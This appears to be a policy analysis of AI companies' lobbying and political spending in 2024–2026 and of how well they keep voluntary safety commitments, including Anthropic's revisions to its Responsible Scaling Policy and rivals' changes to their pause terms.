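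Anthropic's part in SB 1047 is the clearest case of a company changing the text of an AI safety bill. In July 2024, it said it would support the bill if legislators amended it. They then made two changes Anthropic had asked for, dropping a planned new state agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. The AI Now Institute accuses Anthropic of waffling because, even after these changes, the company would say only that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

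Anthropic, the company that talks most about safety, had asked for the changes, which weakened the bill. It is less clear whether they were bad for the public. Anthropic thought nobody yet knew enough to write detailed safety rules, so it was better to hold companies responsible for results. Critics answered that the bill was meant to prevent a catastrophe, and that a lawsuit afterwards would come too late.

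Governor Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. Eight Democratic members of Congress had written to him with concerns about its effect on California's "innovation economy", and Nancy Pelosi, a former Speaker of the House, had also criticized it. Newsom said the bill covered models because they were large and expensive, even if people used them for nothing dangerous. These reasons resemble the companies' arguments, but we can't tell from that whether the companies persuaded him, frightened him or merely agreed with him.

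It is also hard to tell whether lobbying weakened New York's RAISE Act. The legislature passed a version with a maximum fine of $10 million for a first violation, but the version Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign in December 2025 cut this to $1 million. Technology companies and investors had lobbied hard against the bill, but the lower figure also matches California's, and Hochul said she wanted the two states to have a common standard. If she would otherwise have signed the original bill, the lobbying saved companies up to $9 million per first violation and probably much more on later ones, but it saved them nothing if she would have copied California anyway.

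The broadest dispute is about *pre-emption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 Trump and congressional leaders were again trying to stop states from enforcing such laws, according to a statement by the campaign group Demand Progress published by Radio Free (2026).

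Pre-emption could strengthen regulation if Congress replaced a patchwork of weak state laws with a strict national one. A company that says it wants consistent rules may be sincere if it asks Congress to override state laws only as part of a national law that is at least as demanding. If it would accept an override without national rules to replace the state laws, it probably wants no rules.

### What $79 million bought

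AI investors and executives also spent money to influence who would write the laws. Most of it went through *super PACs*, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must name their donors, but a donor can avoid being named by giving to a nonprofit that doesn't have to disclose its donors and can pass the money on to a super PAC.

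Two opposing networks dominated the 2026 midterm elections. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state rules. Leading the Future (2026) told the Federal Election Commission that it raised $50.3 million in its first four and a half months, through the end of 2025. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker that the writer Molly White built from these filings, puts the network's total for the whole campaign at $80.8 million. Four people provided about 93% of that total. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million between them.

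The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its three super PACs belong to a nonprofit, Public First Action. The nonprofit says it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). The biggest known donor is Anthropic, which gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July.

Anthropic's money did not directly pay for the campaign advertisements. When it announced the second gift, Anthropic (2026) said the group could use both gifts only for public education and policy work. But if Public First Action would have spent $20 million on public education anyway, a $20 million gift for that purpose lets it spend other donors' money on elections. Amodei also gave the network $1 million of his own money.

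We don't know who most of those other donors are. Public First Action passes money on to its super PACs, and Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised this arrangement for hiding the original source of money, which the law would otherwise make public. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit with secret donors, but its largest contributions are public. A network that campaigns for AI companies to be more open weakens its own case if voters can't find out who funds it.

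| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending for or against candidates | $37.6 million | At least $23 million |
| Largest disclosed backers | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Anthropic, for non-election work only |
| Policy aim | Light rules, set nationally | Stronger safeguards |

The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him in the Democratic primary in June. Groups that favour AI safety spent $19 million for him, according to Fortune (2026), but he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. On election night, he told the AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them.

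Leading the Future could say it had defeated its main target, but it had helped to replace one supporter of AI safety with another. The side that spent more than twice as much as the other lost. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $21.3 million on this race, out of $50.7 million on all the primaries.

The candidates backed by Leading the Future did much better elsewhere. CNBC reported at one point in the campaign that 25 of the 28 had won their primaries and only one had lost. This record doesn't show that the group's support decided those races, because a group can do as well by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. By late October, according to Sledge's figures, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. Donors may still benefit from backing a certain winner, who will probably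 return their calls.

The advertisements also didn't always ask voters what they thought of AI. For the investigative group Bellingcat, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. Another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Even if these advertisements changed some votes, the candidates can't have learned much from them about what their voters wanted Congress to do about AI.

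In November, Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Two of Leading the Future's super PACs had spent $4.8 million supporting her, the most the group spent on any competitive general-election race. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 seats, and that most of the Republicans backed by either side in the closest races lost. Republicans did badly in general, so AI money may have neither helped nor hurt them much. The same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Altman had concluded in October that AI money in politics was not working.

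Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) is more pessimistic. It counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies and their leaders, and argues that industries that spend this much tend to get the policies they paid for. But that total combines gifts from Anthropic and from Leading the Future's donors, even though the two sides want different laws. Much of the money went to a fight within the industry, so the two sides can't both have got the policies they paid for.

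Campaign money can also influence politicians without winning an election. Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish critics and reward friends. A legislator who saw $8 million spent to defeat Bores might decide to leave AI alone, but she might equally notice that $19 million went toward defending him. Researchers could look for this effect by checking whether legislators in competitive primaries have sponsored fewer AI bills since the super PACs appeared, compared with colleagues in safe seats.

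### Defeats, divisions and rivals

The companies' defeats are good evidence that they don't control AI law. California and New York both passed safety laws that much of the industry had opposed, and all but one of the U.S. senators who voted rejected the ban on state laws. However, a company can lose the vote on a bill and still get most of what it wanted in the text. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were both milder than the bills that legislators had originally passed, and both let each company write its own safety framework.

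The split between Anthropic and Leading the Future's donors also makes it hard to describe the AI industry as a single body that captures the government. Politicians can play the two sides off against each other, and each side has a reason to expose the other's tactics. But the companies may still agree on issues that matter to outsiders. Neither network is campaigning mainly for artists' copyright or against using AI to monitor workers, so a legislator who heard only from these two could think she had heard a full debate.

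In June 2026 the US government suspended Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models. A government that simply served the leading developers would be unlikely to do this to one of them. The suspension is weaker evidence against capture by somebody else, because Anthropic's rivals and opponents also had influence in Washington. It would be stronger evidence against capture if the government held every company's models to the same standard. If the government acted after a competitor asked it to and ignored similar problems in that competitor's models, the suspension would be evidence for capture.

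People who doubt that AI companies want to shut out rivals often argue that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules that would do so. These firms have usually fought regulation, on subjects such as privacy and competition. Wei and colleagues' interviews fit this argument, since only three of the 17 experts discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One expert said that developers did not yet have enough of an AI business to be thinking about protecting it. Another said that legal barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, because few companies can afford one.

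Those reasons were better in early 2024 than they are now, because Anthropic has since gained a very large business to protect and its open-weight competitors are much cheaper. The history also has some exceptions. In 2021 Zuckerberg proposed that online platforms should keep their legal immunity for what users post only if they had systems for finding unlawful material, which Facebook already had and many smaller platforms didn't. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal could have protected OpenAI in a similar way. Neither proposal became law, and the companies put far more effort into resisting rules than into promoting these ideas.

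A rule can also start to exclude small companies without anyone planning it. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) points out that the frontier moves quickly, so a law that covers only the most advanced models today will cover many ordinary ones in a few years. By then, it may apply to firms that can't afford to comply. Large companies could benefit without lobbying, just by not mentioning the problem when the law came up for review.

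### Telling capture from advocacy

Officials would probably write worse laws if they didn't listen to AI companies, which know far more than anyone else about their own models. But this dependence also makes regulatory capture likely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is especially prone to it because the technology changes fast, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms have most of the resources. An official who adopts a company's proposal might not know whether the company has informed or misled her.

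Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match what one group wants without that group having captured anyone. To show capture, we would need evidence that a company's pressure changed the rule and that the public was worse off as a result. Letters, meeting records and successive drafts can help show the company's influence. Harm to the public is harder to show, because people disagree about what the public needs. The experts Wei and colleagues consulted gave 14 different goals for AI regulation. Someone who mainly wants faster innovation may think Newsom's veto served the public well.

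Ball's own proposal, for example, could end up serving either the public or AI developers. Private bodies licensed by the government would certify developers that met a high standard of care, and certified developers would be protected from some lawsuits when customers misused their models. The AI Now Institute condemns SB 813, a California bill that offered a similar exchange, as a legal shield. The public might gain if certification made companies much safer than the threat of lawsuits does. But the certifying bodies would compete for customers, and developers would have reason to choose the most lenient. Ball recognises this danger and includes safeguards. If the certifiers never refused anyone and the government never withdrew a licence from a lax one, it would be reasonable to call the system captured by the industry.

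Researchers could start with the bills that have already passed. For each amendment to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, they could record who asked for it, who objected, and what reasons legislators gave. Amendments that companies wanted and independent experts opposed would be the most revealing. It would look like capture if legislators usually sided with the companies without checking their claims, and like ordinary advocacy if they checked the claims and turned companies down about as often as they turned down other groups with equally good arguments.

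## How many promises companies keep

Laws like California's and New York's, which rely on companies' own safety frameworks, work much better if companies usually do what they say. Several groups have tried to measure this. By the most thorough count, companies could show they had done about half of what they promised the White House in 2023. The figures for some other pledges are a little higher, but nearly all of these figures depend on what companies choose to publish.

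### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that eventually signed the 2023 commitments. The White House had worded its eight commitments loosely, so the researchers broke them into 30 indicators, each pairing a short excerpt from the text with a test. A company got one point for each test that its own public documents showed it passed. The researchers ignored leaks, news reports and anything that appeared after 2024.

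One indicator is based on the companies' commitment to protect *model weights*, or trained parameters, which included "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". To earn the point, a company had to state that it restricted access to the weights themselves. Rules about who could see its code or data did not count. Anthropic got no point because its policy described tools for managing access but did not specifically say that they covered the weights. OpenAI and Microsoft each got one because they described a secure research environment with access controls. Two researchers went through each company's documents separately, recording a score, a source and a quotation. Their scores differed in about a quarter of the 480 cases, and the whole team discussed each of those cases until it agreed.

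The average score was 52%, according to Wang and colleagues. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, came last with 13%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
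| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| *Red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model cause harm | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |

The highest and lowest figures are both misleading. Half the companies had no models that produced audio or images, and the researchers gave them full marks for labelling such content anyway. Without those automatic points, the overall average would be about 50%.

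The 17% average for protecting model weights counts Palantir, a data-analysis company, as a zero, but the paper's detailed table gives it full marks, which would raise the average to 23%. More importantly, several of the companies that scored zero mainly build products on other companies' models, so they have few weights to protect. Meta also scored zero, but it was giving away the weights of its best model. The average was 44% among the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, a safety association of large developers. That is still poor, but it is a much fairer estimate for the companies whose weights thieves would most want to steal.

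The Forum's members also took the top six places overall. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Large developers may be more careful, or they may just have more staff to write about what they do.

A company might do more than it publishes. In 2024, a journalist at MIT Technology Review questioned the seven original signatories, and six replied. Wang and colleagues report that the answers showed progress on red-teaming and watermarks but less on sharing information and public reporting. The companies had every reason to mention any good work they hadn't published, so unpublished work probably doesn't explain all the low scores.

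### Promises made in Seoul and Munich

In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, every signatory promised, among other things, to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had done so. The other eight include all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Two of the eight had partly complied. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Counting both would raise the share from 60% to 70%.

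The largest American developers all published frameworks, so this promise could be considered largely kept at the frontier. The signatories also made a harder promise, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Nobody has a compliance rate for that promise, because outsiders seldom know when a model has reached a threshold.

A company may also publish a framework and not follow it. xAI's framework committed it to sharing the results of its safety tests, but the company released its Grok 4 model without a *model card*, the document in which developers usually report such results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites this example to warn that its own method, which takes frameworks at face value, may overrate companies that write good promises and then ignore them.

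In February 2024, 27 technology companies signed an accord in Munich on AI and elections. They made eight promises, such as to detect deceptive AI-generated content and to educate voters about it. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, examined what the companies later said they had done. They had three opportunities to report, and on average their reports addressed 66% of the promises. Even a vague statement could count as addressing a promise. The social network X, for instance, told a senator that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, without describing anything they had done. Google did much better, reporting among other things a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers.

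The companies were more responsive to a senator than to the Brennan Center. When Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the signatories, 85% gave him some information. When the Brennan Center asked, 12 of the 27 replied. Warner could not punish a company for breaking the accord, but he could cause it trouble in other ways. The Brennan Center accepted all the companies' claims without checking them, and the accord gave outsiders no way to check them.

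The White House accord of September 2026 is too recent to score. Its six signatories have until 31 December to hire external auditors, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

### Grades for safety in general

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades how responsibly companies behave, whether or not they promised to. The campaign group collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew about, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute converted the grades to points (4 for an A, 3 for a B, and so on), averaged them within each area, then averaged the six areas.

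The earlier scores in this table come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
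| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 (F) |

Companies did best at sharing information, for which Anthropic got a B+. They did worst at preparing for AI that people might be unable to control, where the top grade was a D+ and six companies failed. The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause development. They also complained that no company had run a controlled trial to test whether its flagship model helps people do serious harm, and that almost none let independent experts review their safety tests.

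Most of the grade changes since the winter are too small to mean much. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03 to 2.28, which the Institute still calls a C+ elsewhere in the same document. Two of the eight earlier reviewers also left, a new one joined, and the Institute added indicators for serious incidents and military use.

xAI's fall is harder to dismiss, because its grades went down in four of the six areas. However, one of the two largest drops was in information sharing, and xAI failed to return the Institute's survey for the first time since the Index began. So xAI may have become less careful, less open, or both.

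These grades are weaker evidence of kept promises than the White House scores, because a company could earn a good grade without promising anything, or fail despite keeping every promise if it had promised very little. But the indicators include four sets of safety tests that outsiders can run on the models themselves, and a company can't do well on those just by writing a good policy.

### What the scores measure

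A score based on public documents can rank companies in the wrong order. Suppose one company keeps 24 of 30 promises but publishes proof of only 15, while another keeps 18 of 30 and publishes proof of all 18. The first would score 50% and the second 60%, even though the first kept more promises. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight White House commitments required companies to publish anything, and that a company may have good reason to keep its security details private. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

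A company's rank depends on what an index measures. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, including the data and computing power behind them. IBM got 95 for transparency but only 53% for the White House commitments. The five Frontier Model Forum members it scored finished around the middle, although Forum members had taken the top six places for the White House commitments.

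Vague promises create a different problem, because almost any large company could claim to have kept them. The companies promised, for example, to "empower" their trust and safety teams, to advance privacy and to protect children. Their scores on such promises depend mostly on the standard the researchers chose. The standard for protecting children was fairly lenient. Meta got the point for working with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The standard for helping citizens understand AI was stricter. It required a lasting educational programme that covered the technology's nature, abilities, limits and effects, and no company met it. If the researchers had been strict about the first promise and lenient about the second, Meta might have lost the first point and gained the second for the same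 conduct.

Graders' own views can also affect the results. The AI Safety Index grades companies partly on whether they have endorsed a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it, and on whether they answered the Institute's survey. A company could decline both and still test its models very carefully. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers share the Institute's fears about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safety controls.

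This bias, if it exists, probably doesn't change the overall results much. The ban and the survey both fall under information sharing, which makes up a sixth of the overall score. If the reviewers had given Mistral an A there instead of a D−, its overall score would have risen from 0.33 to about 0.88, still a D−. The reviewers' fears seem most likely to influence the grades for controlling future AI. Without that area, Anthropic's score would be about 2.9, just short of a B. A panel without those fears might grade every area more gently, but it would probably still rank the same three companies highest, as the companies' scores for the White House commitments also suggest.

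An average also gives a trivial promise as much weight as a vital one. A company that kept 29 promises and broke only the one about releasing dangerous models would score 97%. So we can't treat 52% as the chance that a company will keep its next promise, especially one that is expensive to keep.

We also can't tell from the scores whether the promises changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would surely have done that without the White House. To find out, we would need to compare the companies' practices before and after they signed, and preferably also compare them with similar companies that never signed.

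### Do companies keep the promises that suit them?

Perhaps companies keep the promises that help their business and neglect those that only cost money. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) provides some direct evidence. Its interviews with developers found that companies often give low priority to disclosing things like the source of their data or the labour behind content moderation, unless disclosure would help sell the product or satisfy a regulator.

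The White House scores allow a rougher but broader test. Whether a promise helps a business is a matter of judgement, but some cases are fairly clear.

| Promise | Likely effect on the business | All 16 companies | Six Forum members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | Helps: advertises the product | 16 | 6 |
| List prohibited uses | Helps: may reduce liability | 15 | 6 |
| Include AI in rewards for finding bugs | Helps: finds flaws cheaply | 7 | 6 |
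| Limit access to weights | Helps: protects a valuable asset | 3 or 4 | 3 |
| Do safety research | Mostly a cost | 12 | 6 |
| Publish tests for severe dangers | Mostly a cost | 5 | 5 |
| Publish results of adversarial testing | Mostly a cost | 5 | 3 |
| Red-team for every listed risk | Mostly a cost | 2 | 2 |
| Teach the public about AI | Mostly a cost | 0 | 0 |

The best support comes from the promises about public reporting. Secrecy can't explain these scores, because what the companies promised was to publish. Every company described its model's abilities, but only five published tests for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and only five published the results of adversarial testing.

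However, all five companies that published tests for severe dangers were Forum members. Several of the other ten had no frontier model, and the maker of an image generator may have little reason to test whether the tool can help build a weapon. Among Forum members, six reported abilities and five reported severe dangers, so the gap almost disappears. Adversarial testing fits the hypothesis better, since only half of the members published results.

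Two findings count against the hypothesis. Safety research is expensive, yet 12 companies did some, including every Forum member. A developer could lose a fortune if its model were stolen, yet few companies showed that they had limited access to their weights. They may well have done so without disclosing it. If so, the hypothesis fits what companies disclose better than what they do, since a developer gains from protecting its weights but not from telling the public how.

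Other evidence about disclosure mostly fits this narrower claim. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents to see what 13 organisations had disclosed about their models' effects. Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that technology companies helped to found, so it is unlikely to share all of the Future of Life Institute's aims. It found that the leading organisations had made significant progress in sharing how people use their models, but only moderate progress in reporting incidents and policy violations. The other organisations had made limited progress on incidents. Companies have more reason to publish usage figures, which make a product look popular, than incident reports, which can attract lawsuits.

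The Transparency Index also found that developers selling mainly to other businesses scored above average. A bank buying a model can insist on seeing the documentation, which an ordinary ChatGPT user cannot do.

But Partnership on AI also found developers warning that AI may hurt entry-level workers, which is not good publicity. A supporter of the hypothesis could answer that such warnings make a company look responsible, just as safety research helps it recruit scientists. We could explain any kept promise that way, but then no evidence could count against the hypothesis.

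In a fairer test, people who haven't seen the scores would rate how much each promise would burden a company and how much the company would gain. Researchers could then check whether those ratings predict which promises companies keep, comparing only companies of similar size that build similar models. Auditors with inside access could also check a sample of promises. If they found that companies were protecting their model weights well but not disclosing it, the low scores would reflect poor disclosure, which needs a different remedy from a failure to act.

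## What companies do when a promise becomes costly

If companies mostly keep the promises that suit them, we can't predict from their record on easy promises what they will do when a promise threatens their profits or their lead. Few cases exist to learn from, because a promise to hold back a dangerous model is easy to keep until a company has one, and the results are mixed. In about a week in early 2026, Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety promise, and it also lost its work for the American military because it would not give up two other restrictions.

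### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September. The policy sorted safeguards into *AI Safety Levels*, loosely modelled on the American government's levels for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic put its own models at level 2 and thought the level 3 requirements might become relevant in a year or two. On the second page, in bold type, it promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build them got ahead of its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

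Anthropic could always amend the policy with its board's approval, but the policy's only escape clause was narrow. Anthropic said it could imagine loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and that it would consult governments first. Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

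The second version, of October 2024, had a much wider clause. As worded in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it applied even if another developer was only about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed "a serious risk for the world". Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, since its models would add little to the danger. It would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act. The opening summary still called the policy a "public commitment" not to build or release, without adequate safeguards, models that could cause a catastrophe, and the exception appeared in a footnote on page 13.

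Anthropic also changed some smaller promises shortly before they would have become demanding. In 2023 it promised to define the tests for level 4 before training a level 3 model, but it dropped this promise in March 2025. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for level 3, so it no longer had to protect its models from employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Later that month it applied the level 3 protections for the first time.

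Anthropic's reasons for the May change were plausible. Few employees could steal a model, and someone who wanted help with a weapon was more likely to jailbreak Claude than to steal it. But a company that relaxes a standard in the month it has to meet it will struggle to persuade outsiders that the standard restrained it.

Anthropic has been open about some of its lapses. In October 2024 it listed four ways it had fallen short of the letter of its Responsible Scaling Policy in the policy's first year. In one case, it finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The new version of the policy extended the deadline to six months to avoid rushed testing.

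### What version 3.0 dropped and added

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It removed the language implying that it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. It also turned its promise to protect future models from theft by hostile states into a recommendation for the industry. It kept the level 3 protections and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did.

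The rewrite added two kinds of document. *Risk Reports*, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, assess the danger from its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. They also cover some models that only its own staff use. A *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals for safety work, such as research projects on unusually strong security. Anthropic (2026) stressed that these goals are not hard commitments but said it would openly grade its progress.

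Williams and Freund, who analysed the change for GovAI, point out that under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't have similar ones. Under the new policy, it starts with weaker safeguards and raises them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still includes a limited promise to delay, in an appendix. It applies only to a "highly capable" model, such as one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It also promises to delay if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. With several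 rivals close behind, Anthropic will seldom have the evidence that either promise requires.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 but did not restore the general promise to pause. In April it stated that it could still pause when the policy didn't require it, which had never been in doubt. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, which was an improvement. The July revision requires Anthropic to disclose when it removes material from a public report, but allows it to show the full report to as few as 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

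### Karnofsky's reasons

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He mainly argues that the old policy would soon have demanded something Anthropic couldn't do. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach thresholds within two years that called for protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much.

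He doubts that such a pause would have made anyone safer. Some companies just behind the frontier, he writes, would see it "as an opportunity rather than a warning". He also doubts that it would have led the public to demand stricter rules, because Anthropic's tests could not show whether its models were safe or dangerous, and most people would have thought the company was raising a false alarm.

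He also thinks the promise made Anthropic's judgement worse. The company would have had to stop or slow down if it declared a model over one of the higher thresholds, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the model was below it. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. The promise had also stopped motivating people. Staff had worked urgently towards level 3, which was hard but achievable, but the goals for level 4 were so daunting and abstract that the only options seemed to be long shots or gradual improvements.

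This pressure is a good argument against the old arrangement. Anthropic chose to relieve it by reducing the penalty, but it could instead have let somebody else decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

In its policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which every developer would gain if all of them held back. Karnofsky, who works for Anthropic, doesn't think the race is a coordination problem, because he believes some rivals would rather win than reach any agreement. A promise to hold back if others do could help start cooperation if Anthropic is right, but if Karnofsky is right, it achieves little until a government restrains the companies that refuse. He doesn't name these companies, so outsiders can't check his judgement of them.

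The policy also acknowledges that the situation it describes, in which careful developers stop and reckless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". That means Anthropic withdrew the promise before keeping it became too burdensome, because it expected that to happen.

### Did people rely on the promise?

Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never a main goal when he helped METR design these policies, and that METR's original proposal suggested an escape clause. But he admits that Anthropic was responsible for the impression its policy gave that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", or making a commitment it couldn't later abandon.

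Anthropic did a lot to create the belief that its scaling policy was binding. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company wrote that it was "unilaterally adopting" its own and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, now its head of alignment research, quoted the bold sentence on the policy's second page and called such objections "exceedingly lazy takes". After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said he had meant only that it drew clear lines, not that the company would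 never move them.

Not all of these critics think Anthropic should have kept the promise. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz gives the company credit for admitting the change in advance instead of waiting until it wanted to release a dangerous model. Their complaint is that Anthropic had already benefited from the promise. Some people who wanted to slow AI down had accepted it as a compromise, and employees had used it to justify working there. Critics had tolerated Anthropic for more than two years in return for the promise, and they couldn't undo that once the company dropped it.

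The evidence of what employees said is good, since some of it is in writing, but there is weaker evidence of how many people acted differently because of it. Records of people who took jobs at Anthropic or stopped campaigning against it because of the promise would strengthen the charge. Still, the case gives some support to the elite view. The company's leaders and senior staff gained trust from a promise they could later rewrite with the board's approval, and many of them became very rich in the meantime. This doesn't mean they planned it, because Karnofsky's reasons would also persuade someone with nothing to gain.

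Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to accept most of it. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. But they think dropping the promise also lost something, because a company that released a dangerous model despite a public promise would have faced an outcry and perhaps regulators, while a Risk Report that admits an unacceptable risk and justifies the release anyway won't cause the same alarm.

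Critics also say that if no company can be careful alone, as Anthropic argues, then Anthropic should push much harder for laws that bind every company. Its gifts of $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for stronger safeguards, partly answer this criticism.

The competition view explains the rewrite fairly well, since Anthropic's stated reason was fear of falling behind. But on that view, we would expect a company to weaken its promise after a rival catches up or drops a similar one, and Anthropic acted before a rival had forced it to choose. People who think voluntary commitments are useful can point out that the level 3 protections survived. Those protections were expensive but feasible, whereas the general promise to pause set no limit on how much the company might lose.

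### How rivals changed their terms

Anthropic's main American rivals had also promised to stop under some conditions. The wording of their promises comes from successive versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's framework.

| Company | Earlier terms | Later terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2023: only models with a risk score of "high" or below after safeguards "can be developed further" | 2025: "halt further development" at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards; if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, "we may adjust our requirements" |
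| Google DeepMind | 2024: "put on hold further deployment or development", or take other steps, if safeguards aren't ready | 2025: its use of the framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" |
| Meta | 2025: "stop development" if it cannot reduce a critical risk | 2026: keeps a promise to stop in that case |

OpenAI's exception is stricter than the one Anthropic had. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, admit publicly that it was lowering its requirements, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's sentence on other organisations set no such conditions. Meta's promise changed least, but it was weak to begin with, because a model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

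Exceptions like these rely on comparing a company's own contribution with the risk that already exists. Suppose five developers each have a model with an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one model does is about 9.6%. If one developer withdraws its model, the chance falls to about 7.8%. Each developer can truthfully say that holding back alone would make only a small difference, but if all five reason this way, none of them will hold back.

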